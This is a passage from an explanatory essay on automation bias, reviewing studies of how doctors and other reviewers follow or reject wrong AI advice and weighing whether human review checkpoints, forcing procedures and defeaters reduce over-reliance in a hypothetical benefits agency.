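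Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) on 15 invented breast cases. The residents read written reports instead of images, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate off by at least 33 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of every case.

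The ten residents in their early years of training recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and in 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, they got 23 out of 25 right with a sensible estimate and 12 out of 25 with a wrongly reassuring one. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right in 90.7% of cases with a sensible estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

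The written reports may be part of the reason these residents resisted wrong advice when Dratsch's radiologists with a decade of experience did not. A resident who reads a description of a malignant-looking lump can see at once that a low risk estimate doesn't fit, whereas someone with a mammogram has to find and interpret the lump first. The estimates were also wrong half the time, without ten correct ones at the start to build trust. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The residents also answered through an unsupervised online form, so some may have looked things up.

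Of the 150 answers to cases with a wrong estimate, 93 put the case in the right diagnostic category. In about 18 of those 93, the resident still chose the next step that matched the wrong estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe this as delegating responsibility to the AI, and it does look like strong automation bias, because these residents seemed to have understood the evidence. But the residents did not record an answer before seeing the estimate. For some of the 18 answers, the resident may simply not have known what to do next.

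### Mistakes people would have made anyway

A doctor can make the same mistake as an AI assistant without having followed its advice, simply because the case is hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by hiding the assistant's suggestions in some consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, they could see live suggestions from a commercial AI assistant, while in the others it generated suggestions in the background. The assistant made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any.

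When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. So more than two-thirds of the matches that looked like deference would probably have occurred without any advice. The 17-point difference might be automation bias, but with so few doctors it could also be chance (P = 0.09).

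In the same experiment, the assistant helped overall. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The comparison favors the assistant because the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. At least one of the researchers is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

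Another way to separate bias from ordinary error is to ask for the doctor's own answer first. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, did this with 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, who each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. The doctors could revise each answer after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved significantly, while the specialists did not. When the correct disease was missing from the list, the doctors often failed to improve, and some got worse. Getting worse is stronger evidence of bias, because those doctors gave up a better answer of their own. Failing to improve is hardly evidence of it, since a list without the right answer could not have helped much.

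*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarises a larger experiment that supports the idea that bad advice can be worse than none. Among 223 health professionals, correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, but incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

### When people stop trusting the machine

People also reject good advice, especially after they have seen a system make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

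Something similar may explain why access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors in a trial that Sánchez describes. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or they may have asked the model bad questions, but the trial did not measure which.

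Algorithm aversion is compatible with automation bias, because Dietvorst's participants knew that the model had made mistakes, while a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion usually doesn't know it is wrong. If a checkpoint's trigger works well, the decisions it sends to a reviewer will be wrong more often than the software's other decisions. Once she learns how many were mistakes, she may start overriding correct decisions too. If an agency tested her only with planted errors, she would score very well, because every override would be correct.

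### What raises or lowers the bias

In the medical experiments, experience usually makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, though it rarely protects them completely. In aviation, however, Mosier later found that experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. One possible reason is that experienced pilots have also spent years with automation that nearly always works, whereas experienced radiologists have mainly learned to read mammograms. If so, choosing a reviewer for benefits decisions means considering how long she has worked with software that was usually right, as well as whether she knows benefits law.

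How hard the advice is to check seems to matter a great deal. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when the AI's output is harder to verify independently. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why AI helps so much in some tasks. In one colonoscopy trial, software that marks possible growths raised the share of examinations in which doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a mark by looking at the spot for a few seconds, but to check a diagnosis written in polished prose, she has to do most of the diagnosing herself. This is still a hypothesis, as Sánchez acknowledges, because no trial has varied the difficulty of checking while holding everything else constant.

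The specificity of the recommendation also matters. A doctor who sees a mark on an image still has to reach her own conclusion, whereas a BI-RADS category supplies one. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which showing ratings on several factors, instead of one overall score, helped. In the Belfast case, the software could display "no return flight found" instead of "stop payments from Monday", and the caseworker could compare that with the payroll record.

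The evidence on workload is limited, given its importance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite research in which even expert radiologists became more susceptible to automation bias under a high mental load, but the residents in their own study had no time limit. Most reviewers in these experiments also had far fewer than sixty other files waiting.

The evidence is mixed on whether the advice has to come from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. In Klingbeil's trust game, by contrast, only the AI label had a significant effect. The medical experiment is closer to a reviewer's work, so it probably deserves more weight. It suggests that escalating a case to a senior colleague may not help much if someone's confident endorsement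 is attached.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study efficiently. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the opening set, and half were wrong in the Pakistani trial and the study of residents. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors may make people more cautious, in which case the experiments underestimate how often people would follow a rare one. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, so they may take less care than they would at work, which would have the opposite effect.

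The few results from tools that made their own mistakes are less alarming but still concerning. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of machine readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. BrainFacts describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, a gain of about nine correct readings per hundred. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, or fewer than two per hundred readings.

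The largest test in practice is a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it is not a sign of harm, since the rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had been less careful when it flagged nothing.

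*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for deference more directly, by comparing clinical notes from real consultations in which doctors did or did not have the chatbot's help. The two sets of notes were nearly indistinguishable, which the paper presents as compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about routine patients, but if doctors copied the chatbot only in the few cases where it was wrong, the notes as a whole would still look the same.

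## Why a checkpoint might reduce the bias, and why it might not

People who work with a reliable system get used to agreeing with it. A caseworker who has approved a hundred sound stop orders this week has little reason to treat the next one differently, and agreeing takes one click. A checkpoint breaks this routine because one click no longer completes the decision. She has to do something else, and that may be enough to make her open the payroll record.

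The checkpoint also gives the reviewer a reason for the hold. Software that compares benefit claims with airline records has no information about rent or food. If the screen shows that the order would take 18% of the income of a household with two children, the reviewer has to consider something the recommendation left out. Jovchevski and colleagues favour this kind of friction because they think a recommendation should be one input to a person's judgement rather than a settled answer.

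But a moral reason only tells the reviewer that a wrong stop would do serious harm. It gives her no evidence that this stop is wrong, so she may simply confirm the order and feel worse about it. Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss "defeaters", messages that give her grounds to doubt the recommendation. An undercutting defeater gives her reason to doubt the data, such as a note that airline records don't cover land crossings. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as the Belfast wages. A hold that displays a defeater should work better than one that only describes the stakes, although too many defeaters would overload the reviewer or teach her to ignore them. Explaining why the software recommended the stop might even increase automation bias, as explanations sometimes did in research that Jovchevski and colleagues cite.

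### Silence as clearance

The main objection to checkpoints is that the trigger is itself automated. If it lets a decision through, a caseworker may conclude that the decision is morally acceptable and miss a problem she would otherwise have noticed. Suppose a stop order would cost a claimant only 4% of her income, but the letter will go to the home of a violent partner she has left. The trigger checks only income, so it doesn't fire, and the caseworker may mistake that for a judgement about the whole case.

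Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection to their reflection machines, that people might defer to the machines. They reply that the risk is limited because the machines present questions, not factual claims. This reply doesn't apply to checkpoints, because a trigger classifies every case by whether it crossed the threshold, and people can defer to that classification as they would to any other.

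Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested how people respond when an aid raises no alarm. In their experiments, 152 students searched mammograms for cancers that the researchers had pasted in. Each student saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the aid flagged 20 of those 30. In two experiments, a message appeared only on suspicious images. In the other two, every image carried a verdict, such as "Cancer Absent". Overall, the students missed more of the cancers the aid had not flagged, and the gap was larger when every image carried a verdict. An agency that puts a green tick reading "ethics check passed" on every decision the trigger lets through would probably make automation bias worse.

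The evidence about silence alone is weaker. In one of the two experiments without all-clear messages, the students missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no comparison group working without the aid, but they cite earlier experiments that had one. In those, people missed more cancers when the aid failed than when they had no aid. The British breast-screening readers showed the same pattern.

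A checkpoint could also make people less careful before a case reaches it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study in which people examined less of an image on their first look if they knew an aid would check it afterwards. In the benefits agency, the staff who prepare the files might take less care because they expect the checkpoint to catch anything serious.

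Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning about the aid's failures made no difference, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance. If the trigger misses one wrong decision in five, the agency would therefore do better to tell its staff so plainly than to add a line about using their own judgement.

### How good the reviewer has to be

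As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The trigger catches 80 of the wrong decisions but also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 sound ones. It holds 575 decisions in total, about 14% of which are wrong. The other 9,425 go through, including 20 wrong ones.

Whether this is an improvement depends on four proportions:

- *s* is the share of wrong decisions that the trigger flags.
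- *r* is the share of those flagged wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects.
- *u* is the share of unflagged wrong decisions that somebody still catches.
- *b* is the share of all wrong decisions that staff caught before the checkpoint existed.

The checkpoint catches more wrong decisions than the old arrangement if

*s·r + (1 − s)·u > b*

Here *s* is 0.8. Say that staff used to catch 30 of the 100 errors, so *b* is 0.3, and that they now assume unflagged decisions are correct and catch none of the errors among them, so *u* is 0. For the checkpoint to help, the reviewer has to correct more than 37.5% of the wrong decisions she receives (0.3 divided by 0.8). The agency stops 40 errors if she corrects half of them, but only 24 if she corrects 30%, which is fewer than the 30 it stopped before.

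If staff stayed as alert as before to unflagged decisions, *u* would be 0.3, and *r* would only have to exceed 0.3. The lost vigilance raises the required rate by 7.5 percentage points. If *u* is still zero but the trigger flags only half the errors, reviewers have to correct more than 60% of the flagged ones. If it flags fewer than 30%, even correcting all of them can't make up the loss.

Zero is a pessimistic value for *u*, since the British readers still found 39% of the cancers that the AI missed. A caseworker can also reasonably spend less time on decisions the trigger lets through. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person with a warning system does best to use two standards of evidence, passing a case more readily when the system raises no alarm. In this example, 1 decision in 100 was wrong before the checkpoint, compared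 with about 1 in 470 among those the trigger lets through. The caseworker would still be making a mistake if she stopped looking altogether or ignored a rent-arrears letter already in front of her.

The rate at which reviewers confirm held decisions is weak evidence about *r*. Doctors dismiss most drug alerts that interrupt them, and users approve most of what AI agents ask to do, but a perfect reviewer at this agency would also confirm 495 of the 575 held decisions, or 86%. After a few weeks in which six out of seven holds prove unnecessary, though, a real reviewer may start confirming them out of habit, which the interruption was supposed to prevent.

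The inequality counts every wrong decision equally, so it can undervalue a moral threshold, which is meant to pick out the most harmful ones. Stopping 24 errors that would each cost a family a fifth of its income could be better than stopping 30 trivial ones. The inequality also leaves out the sound decisions that the reviewer reverses, which matter in judging her performance.

### More reluctant or better at judging

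Suppose the agency tests its reviewers with planted errors before and after it introduces the checkpoint. Their acceptance of wrong recommendations falls from 60% to 40%. That looks like a clear reduction in over-reliance, but their acceptance of right recommendations also falls, from 90% to 78%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes a change in the reviewer's sensitivity from a change in her criterion. Suppose each recommendation makes her suspicious to some degree. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, though some sound ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between her average suspicion of wrong recommendations and her average suspicion of sound ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in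 Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the usual definition, which measures this distance in standard deviations and assumes that both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width. If d′ is zero, she can't tell wrong advice from right. Her criterion is the level of suspicion at which she overrides.

d′ is the difference between the two acceptance rates' positions on a standard bell curve. Before the checkpoint, 90% corresponds to 1.282 and 60% to 0.253, a difference of 1.029. Afterwards, 78% corresponds to 0.772 and 40% to −0.253, a difference of 1.025. d′ is therefore about 1.03 both times, which means the reviewers have become more willing to override but no better at recognising bad advice.

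If they treat the 575 held decisions in the same way, the results are as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected, out of 80 | 32 | 48 |
| Sound decisions reversed, out of 495 | about 50 | about 109 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

With the shift, reviewers correct 16 more errors but also reverse about 59 more sound decisions. If wrongly cutting off a family is more than about four times as bad as continuing to pay one that has moved abroad, the agency should still want more reluctant reviewers. But it might get the same result by telling them to override more often, without building a checkpoint. If the two mistakes do similar harm, the shift does more harm than good, though a report that counted only over-reliance would present it as a success.

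Overall accuracy can also hide such shifts. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two AI tools can lead to equal accuracy while changing how much evidence people require, and reports that expertise did not prevent this.

These calculations also require knowing which decisions are wrong. That is fairly easy in the Belfast case, because the mother either lives in Northern Ireland or doesn't. Moral errors can be harder to establish. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software whose provider sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its standard of fairness. It is unclear whether an employer's reviewer has to accept that standard. If she rejects a shortlist that meets it, one assessor may record a false alarm and another a correct override, so her d′ will depend on the assessor.

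### Errors that hardly ever happen

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established it, as Kunar recounts, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. When researchers slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into a clinic's normal work, trained readers missed it 30% of the time.

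This counts both for and against a checkpoint, because a trigger divides the caseload. In the invented agency, 1% of all decisions were wrong, but the rate was about 14% among the decisions the trigger held and 0.2% among the rest. If caseworkers behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment, they should miss fewer errors among the held decisions and more among the rest. So a checkpoint might improve *r* by concentrating the errors, even if nobody reads the moral reason on the screen. It might also reduce *u* for the families whose cases the trigger missed.

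However, reviewers may not react so strongly. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. A benefits reviewer seldom learns this, so the published experiments may overstate how much more evidence she would need. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results.

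In some tasks where people classify items without feedback, the effect reverses, and they broaden a category as clear examples become rarer. A reviewer who has to decide what counts as hardship, rather than search for a contradictory record, might start to see hardship in milder cases.

A delay alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in one earlier experiment, though Caruso and colleagues cite another in which it helped. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that is right, an interruption could bring a reviewer's attention back to the file, but a longer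 wait might just give it more time to wander.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. The students found more of the Ts in 250 ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 displays that always contained a T and showed them where each planted T was. An agency could plant known errors among the decisions its trigger lets through. But when the researchers used two different letters as targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Planting files like the Belfast one might teach caseworkers to notice land-border cases without helping them spot a three-year-old income figure.

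### A reviewer who cannot act

A reviewer has to act on errors as well as recognise them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which requires a person to understand what the system is doing, from intervention, which requires the opportunity and resources to stop or change it. Suppose the agency's reviewer recognises 60% of the wrong decisions that reach her, but her manager discourages overrides and she acts on only half of those. Then *r* is 0.3, and with the earlier figures the checkpoint does worse than no checkpoint and leaves her name on 56 wrong decisions.

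*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person may take the blame for an automated system's failure although she had little control over it. Her taking the blame protects the system's reputation, just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish sees a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system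 had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. But the local police chief soon suggested that the safety driver might face charges and that Uber probably wasn't at fault.

Elish does not claim that the operators' actions were harmless or that every automated system produces this result. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. A checkpoint reviewer is more exposed to blame. She has the file and an override button, and the log records that she didn't press it, but probably not that she had four minutes per case.

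Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for setups in which a person can only let a process continue or halt it. They expect people in this role to be especially prone to automation bias and fatigue, and to lack the courage to halt the process. A reviewer who could ask for payslips, correct the income figure and send the case back for recalculation would have more influence over the result. But Chiodo and colleagues also find that responsibility becomes harder to assign as people and machines exchange more work. An agency that wants one person to be clearly responsible for each decision therefore has a reason to keep the reviewer's role small, even if that makes her less useful.

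Making people answer for their decisions can still reduce automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Skitka's group in which participants made fewer omission and commission errors if they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable only for a separate tracking task did not reduce these errors. A reviewer whose manager judges her on speed is in much the same position as the participants accountable only for tracking, even if the agency later blames her for mistakes.

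## Experiments that make people think before accepting advice

Accountability may give a reviewer a reason to think harder about a held decision, while cognitive forcing gives her a procedure for doing so. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on an answer, or explicitly rule out another disease. Researchers have since tried similar procedures on people who receive advice from AI, and these experiments come closest to testing the reassessment step of an ethical checkpoint. However, they mostly apply the procedure to every case. They have no moral threshold or trigger, so participants get no signal that one decision matters more than another.

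### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to make meals healthier. Each participant looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing another (for example, the peas instead of the rice), even though the missed ingredient was visible in the photograph.

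The 199 participants, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each tried two designs. There were three forcing procedures:

- **Advice on request:** the participant saw the suggestion only after clicking a button.
- **First answer:** the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the participant spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.

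Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In a sixth condition, people worked without AI. The results for picking the right ingredient to remove were as follows:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
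| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think before accepting advice cut over-reliance by a quarter, a substantial effect for such simple changes to a screen. But they still did far worse than if they had never seen the wrong suggestion. For the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant, although correct answers rose from 3% to 9%.

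The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than waiting half a minute. All three gave people a chance to think before the advice appeared, so the results may not apply to a hold that begins with advice such as "stop payments from Monday" already on the reviewer's screen.

### What the extra thought cost

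Forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy barely moved. The averages imply that when the AI was right, correct choices fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues did not report or test this fall, and it may be chance. If it is real, participants also rejected more good advice, which offset most of the gain because good advice was three times as common as bad. More suspicion of all advice would not explain these results on its own, because with unchanged sensitivity (d′), the same drop in over-reliance would have lowered the 72% to about 57%.

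On these figures, forcing improves total accuracy only if more than about 21% of the recommendations are wrong. In the invented benefits agency, about 14% of the held decisions were wrong, so forcing would slightly reduce the number of correct decisions. As with the more reluctant reviewers, the agency might accept that in return for fewer wrongly stopped payments.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people disliked the designs that worked best, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in preference and trust were not significant. The conclusion relies mainly on a correlation between performing better when the AI's suggestions were wrong and having less trust in the system and less desire to use it. Performing better could easily have lowered people's trust, because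 somebody who has just noticed the AI's mistakes has good reason to trust it less.

Some people gained more than others. The researchers measured participants' "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them into a higher and a lower half. Forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% in the higher half. The drop in the lower half, from 50% to 37%, was not significant. Only the higher half improved significantly on the full decision. But both halves got much better at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower), so the difference between them is smaller than the significance results alone suggest. Oddly, the higher half liked the forcing designs less than the lower half did.

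The experiment predates current language models. Its AI produced a list of ingredients and some numbers, so participants did not have to resist a fluent argument, and their choices about an imaginary lunch affected only a small bonus. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that future systems should force people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. The trigger they propose would depend on the AI's uncertainty and the user's temperament, but not on how much harm a mistake would do.

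### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking for a first answer deserves particular attention because public agencies usually show the advice first. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its estimate, then confirm or modify it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Agudo and colleagues suspected that the estimate acts as an anchor, meaning that people start from it and adjust too little.

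Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. One group saw an assessment from a supposed AI, clicked to confirm or modify it, and then gave a judgement without AI support. The other group gave a judgement before seeing the AI's assessment. The assessment agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

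In two experiments, Agudo and colleagues found that incorrect automated support made people's judgements less accurate, particularly if they received it before judging for themselves. They preregistered the second experiment, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The experiments test automation bias cleanly because all the evidence was on the page and none of it supported the wrong assessment. However, each participant in the first experiment saw only one wrong assessment, and none of them was judging a real person.

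Green and Chen found a similar result in an earlier experiment, which Agudo and colleagues describe. Participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they gave their own estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then answered again. They did worse if they saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. Because this result covers good advice as well as bad, it suggests that people who judged first still used the algorithm's advice. Agudo and colleagues also count the meal experiment as evidence for judging first, but that experiment did not separate the effect of answering first from the effects of the other two procedures.

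However, people who answer before seeing advice may resist good advice as firmly as bad. In a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the program was right 68% of the time, and participants changed only a minority of their predictions. Agudo and colleagues interpret this as low automation bias, but it could equally be under-reliance if the program was more accurate than the participants.

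Asking reviewers to answer before they see the advice has a further problem at an ethical checkpoint, because holding a case reveals what the software recommended. The Belfast reviewer might see only the travel and payroll records and have to answer "does this mother still live in Northern Ireland?" before the software's advice appears. But she knows that cases reach her only when the software has recommended taking money away from a family. The agency could disguise this by mixing in similar files on which the software recommended no action, though it would have to pay her to review them.

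### Questioning an AI's plan

Advice from AI is often much longer than a verdict or a list of ingredients. A system may plan its steps and then write a report, which leaves the user to judge whether the whole approach makes sense. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing procedures on this kind of advice with 214 people and five office writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council minutes. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task. Three of the plans had a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

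Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step in the AI's plan and identified the assumptions it depended on. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked against the planted errors.

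The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered "what if" accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, who clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance", but they showed only that it worked better than the "what if" exercise. That would also happen if the assumptions exercise did nothing and the "what if" exercise distracted people. Neither exercise seemed to make people reject sound work more often. The control group rejected it most often, though the differences were not significant.

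A second analysis, which adjusts for participants' traits and task difficulty, reverses the order of the groups. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group, yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. A coding error might explain the reversal. If the model counted mistakes instead of correct answers, 33% would be the assumptions group's error rate. That would also explain why the adjusted figures make the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although participants did worse on them, and why they show participants who were more open-minded thinkers doing worse. This explanation is a guess, and unless someone confirms it, an agency shouldn't choose a procedure based on this experiment.

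The accompanying interviews with 12 people are more informative about how such an exercise could work. Several participants had gone straight to the draft, and the questions prompted them to return to steps of the plan and source documents they had skipped. One person had skimmed the draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the document. An exercise like this might therefore reduce weak automation bias, in which people never look at the evidence.

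The participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. In the larger experiment, they rated the combination of both exercises as more helpful than either alone, but it did not produce significantly better judgements. An agency that chose its checkpoint by surveying its reviewers could therefore pick a longer one that works no better than a shorter one.

Ghosh and colleagues describe other trials from 2025. De Jong and colleagues showed people only part of the AI's explanation, so they had to work out the rest, and this reduced over-reliance. Kazemitabaar and colleagues made beginner programmers reason through a problem step by step before they saw the AI's code, which kept them from passively copying it. Like the writing exercises, these procedures apply to the task in general, however serious a particular decision is.

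### What is wrong with deferring

A reflection machine goes further than these exercises by questioning the user's decision to accept the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues defend the idea on philosophical grounds. They think strong automation bias, in which a person sees the contradicting evidence but follows the machine anyway, is troubling for reasons beyond the number of errors it causes.

One of their arguments concerns autonomy. A radiologist's software labels a lung nodule as benign. She sees that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked for years, which she knows are warning signs. She judges that he needs a follow-up but discharges him because she considers the software a higher authority. She has acted against her own judgement, so she is no longer governing her own actions in the relevant sense.

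An unsure radiologist who sincerely trusts the software more than her own judgment does not act against her beliefs when she defers to it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, but reply that autonomy also includes the ability to revise one's beliefs, and that a person who keeps deferring after the software has repeatedly been wrong isn't using that ability. They admit that one ignored warning proves little, so the argument applies more to a reviewer's record over several months than to a single decision. An agency that wanted to act on it would have to tell the reviewer which of her past confirmations turned out to be wrong.

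They also partly blame institutions. When only overrides need a long justification, staff learn to see their own judgement as needing defence. Constant reliance on the software also gives them less practice at making judgements. Requiring the same paperwork for confirmations and overrides might help.

Jovchevski and colleagues' most persuasive argument is about what the reviewer owes to other people. Suppose the Belfast mother asks why her payments stopped, and the reviewer answers that the software is usually right. That answer gives a reason to trust the software but doesn't explain why the agency disregarded the mother's wages. They argue that people are involved in such decisions to weigh the reasons in the particular case, and that a reviewer who merely defers defeats that purpose. They also suggest that an error caused by the reviewer's deference is morally worse than the same error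 by a machine with full authority to decide.

That last step is hard to accept from the mother's point of view, since she loses the same money either way. And if the software is more accurate than the reviewer, requiring the reviewer to judge independently could cause more families to lose their payments wrongly. Jovchevski and colleagues can answer that the reviewer may still follow the software after thinking about the case. But this helps only if thinking about it doesn't lead the reviewer to reject too much good advice, which is a real possibility given the arithmetic from the meal experiment.

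Still, by this argument, a checkpoint that did not change the error rate could be worthwhile if it enabled reviewers to give families proper reasons. Researchers could test this by asking reviewers to justify their confirmations and checking whether the answers mention the facts of the case. None of the experiments above scored answers this way.

Defeaters, the messages that give a person grounds to doubt a recommendation, are closer to an ethical checkpoint than reflection machines are. A reflection machine is meant to keep people questioning advice in general, whereas a defeater appears when something suggests that a particular output may be unreliable, and it requires the user to check other evidence. Because a defeater responds to doubt about accuracy, it would not appear for a well-supported recommendation to make a family homeless. Jovchevski and colleagues limit both tools to work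 without severe time pressure, which excludes some of the decisions for which people most want checkpoints.

### Gates in AI-assisted social science

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides a different sort of test, in which a person can actually stop the process. The system uses a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to produce economics papers from a dataset. At three gates, a human researcher must approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and finally publication. She hasn't yet seen the estimates at the first two gates, so she can't approve a weak method because she likes the answer. A benefits agency could similarly have its reviewer decide, before she sees the records, what evidence would justify stopping a payment.
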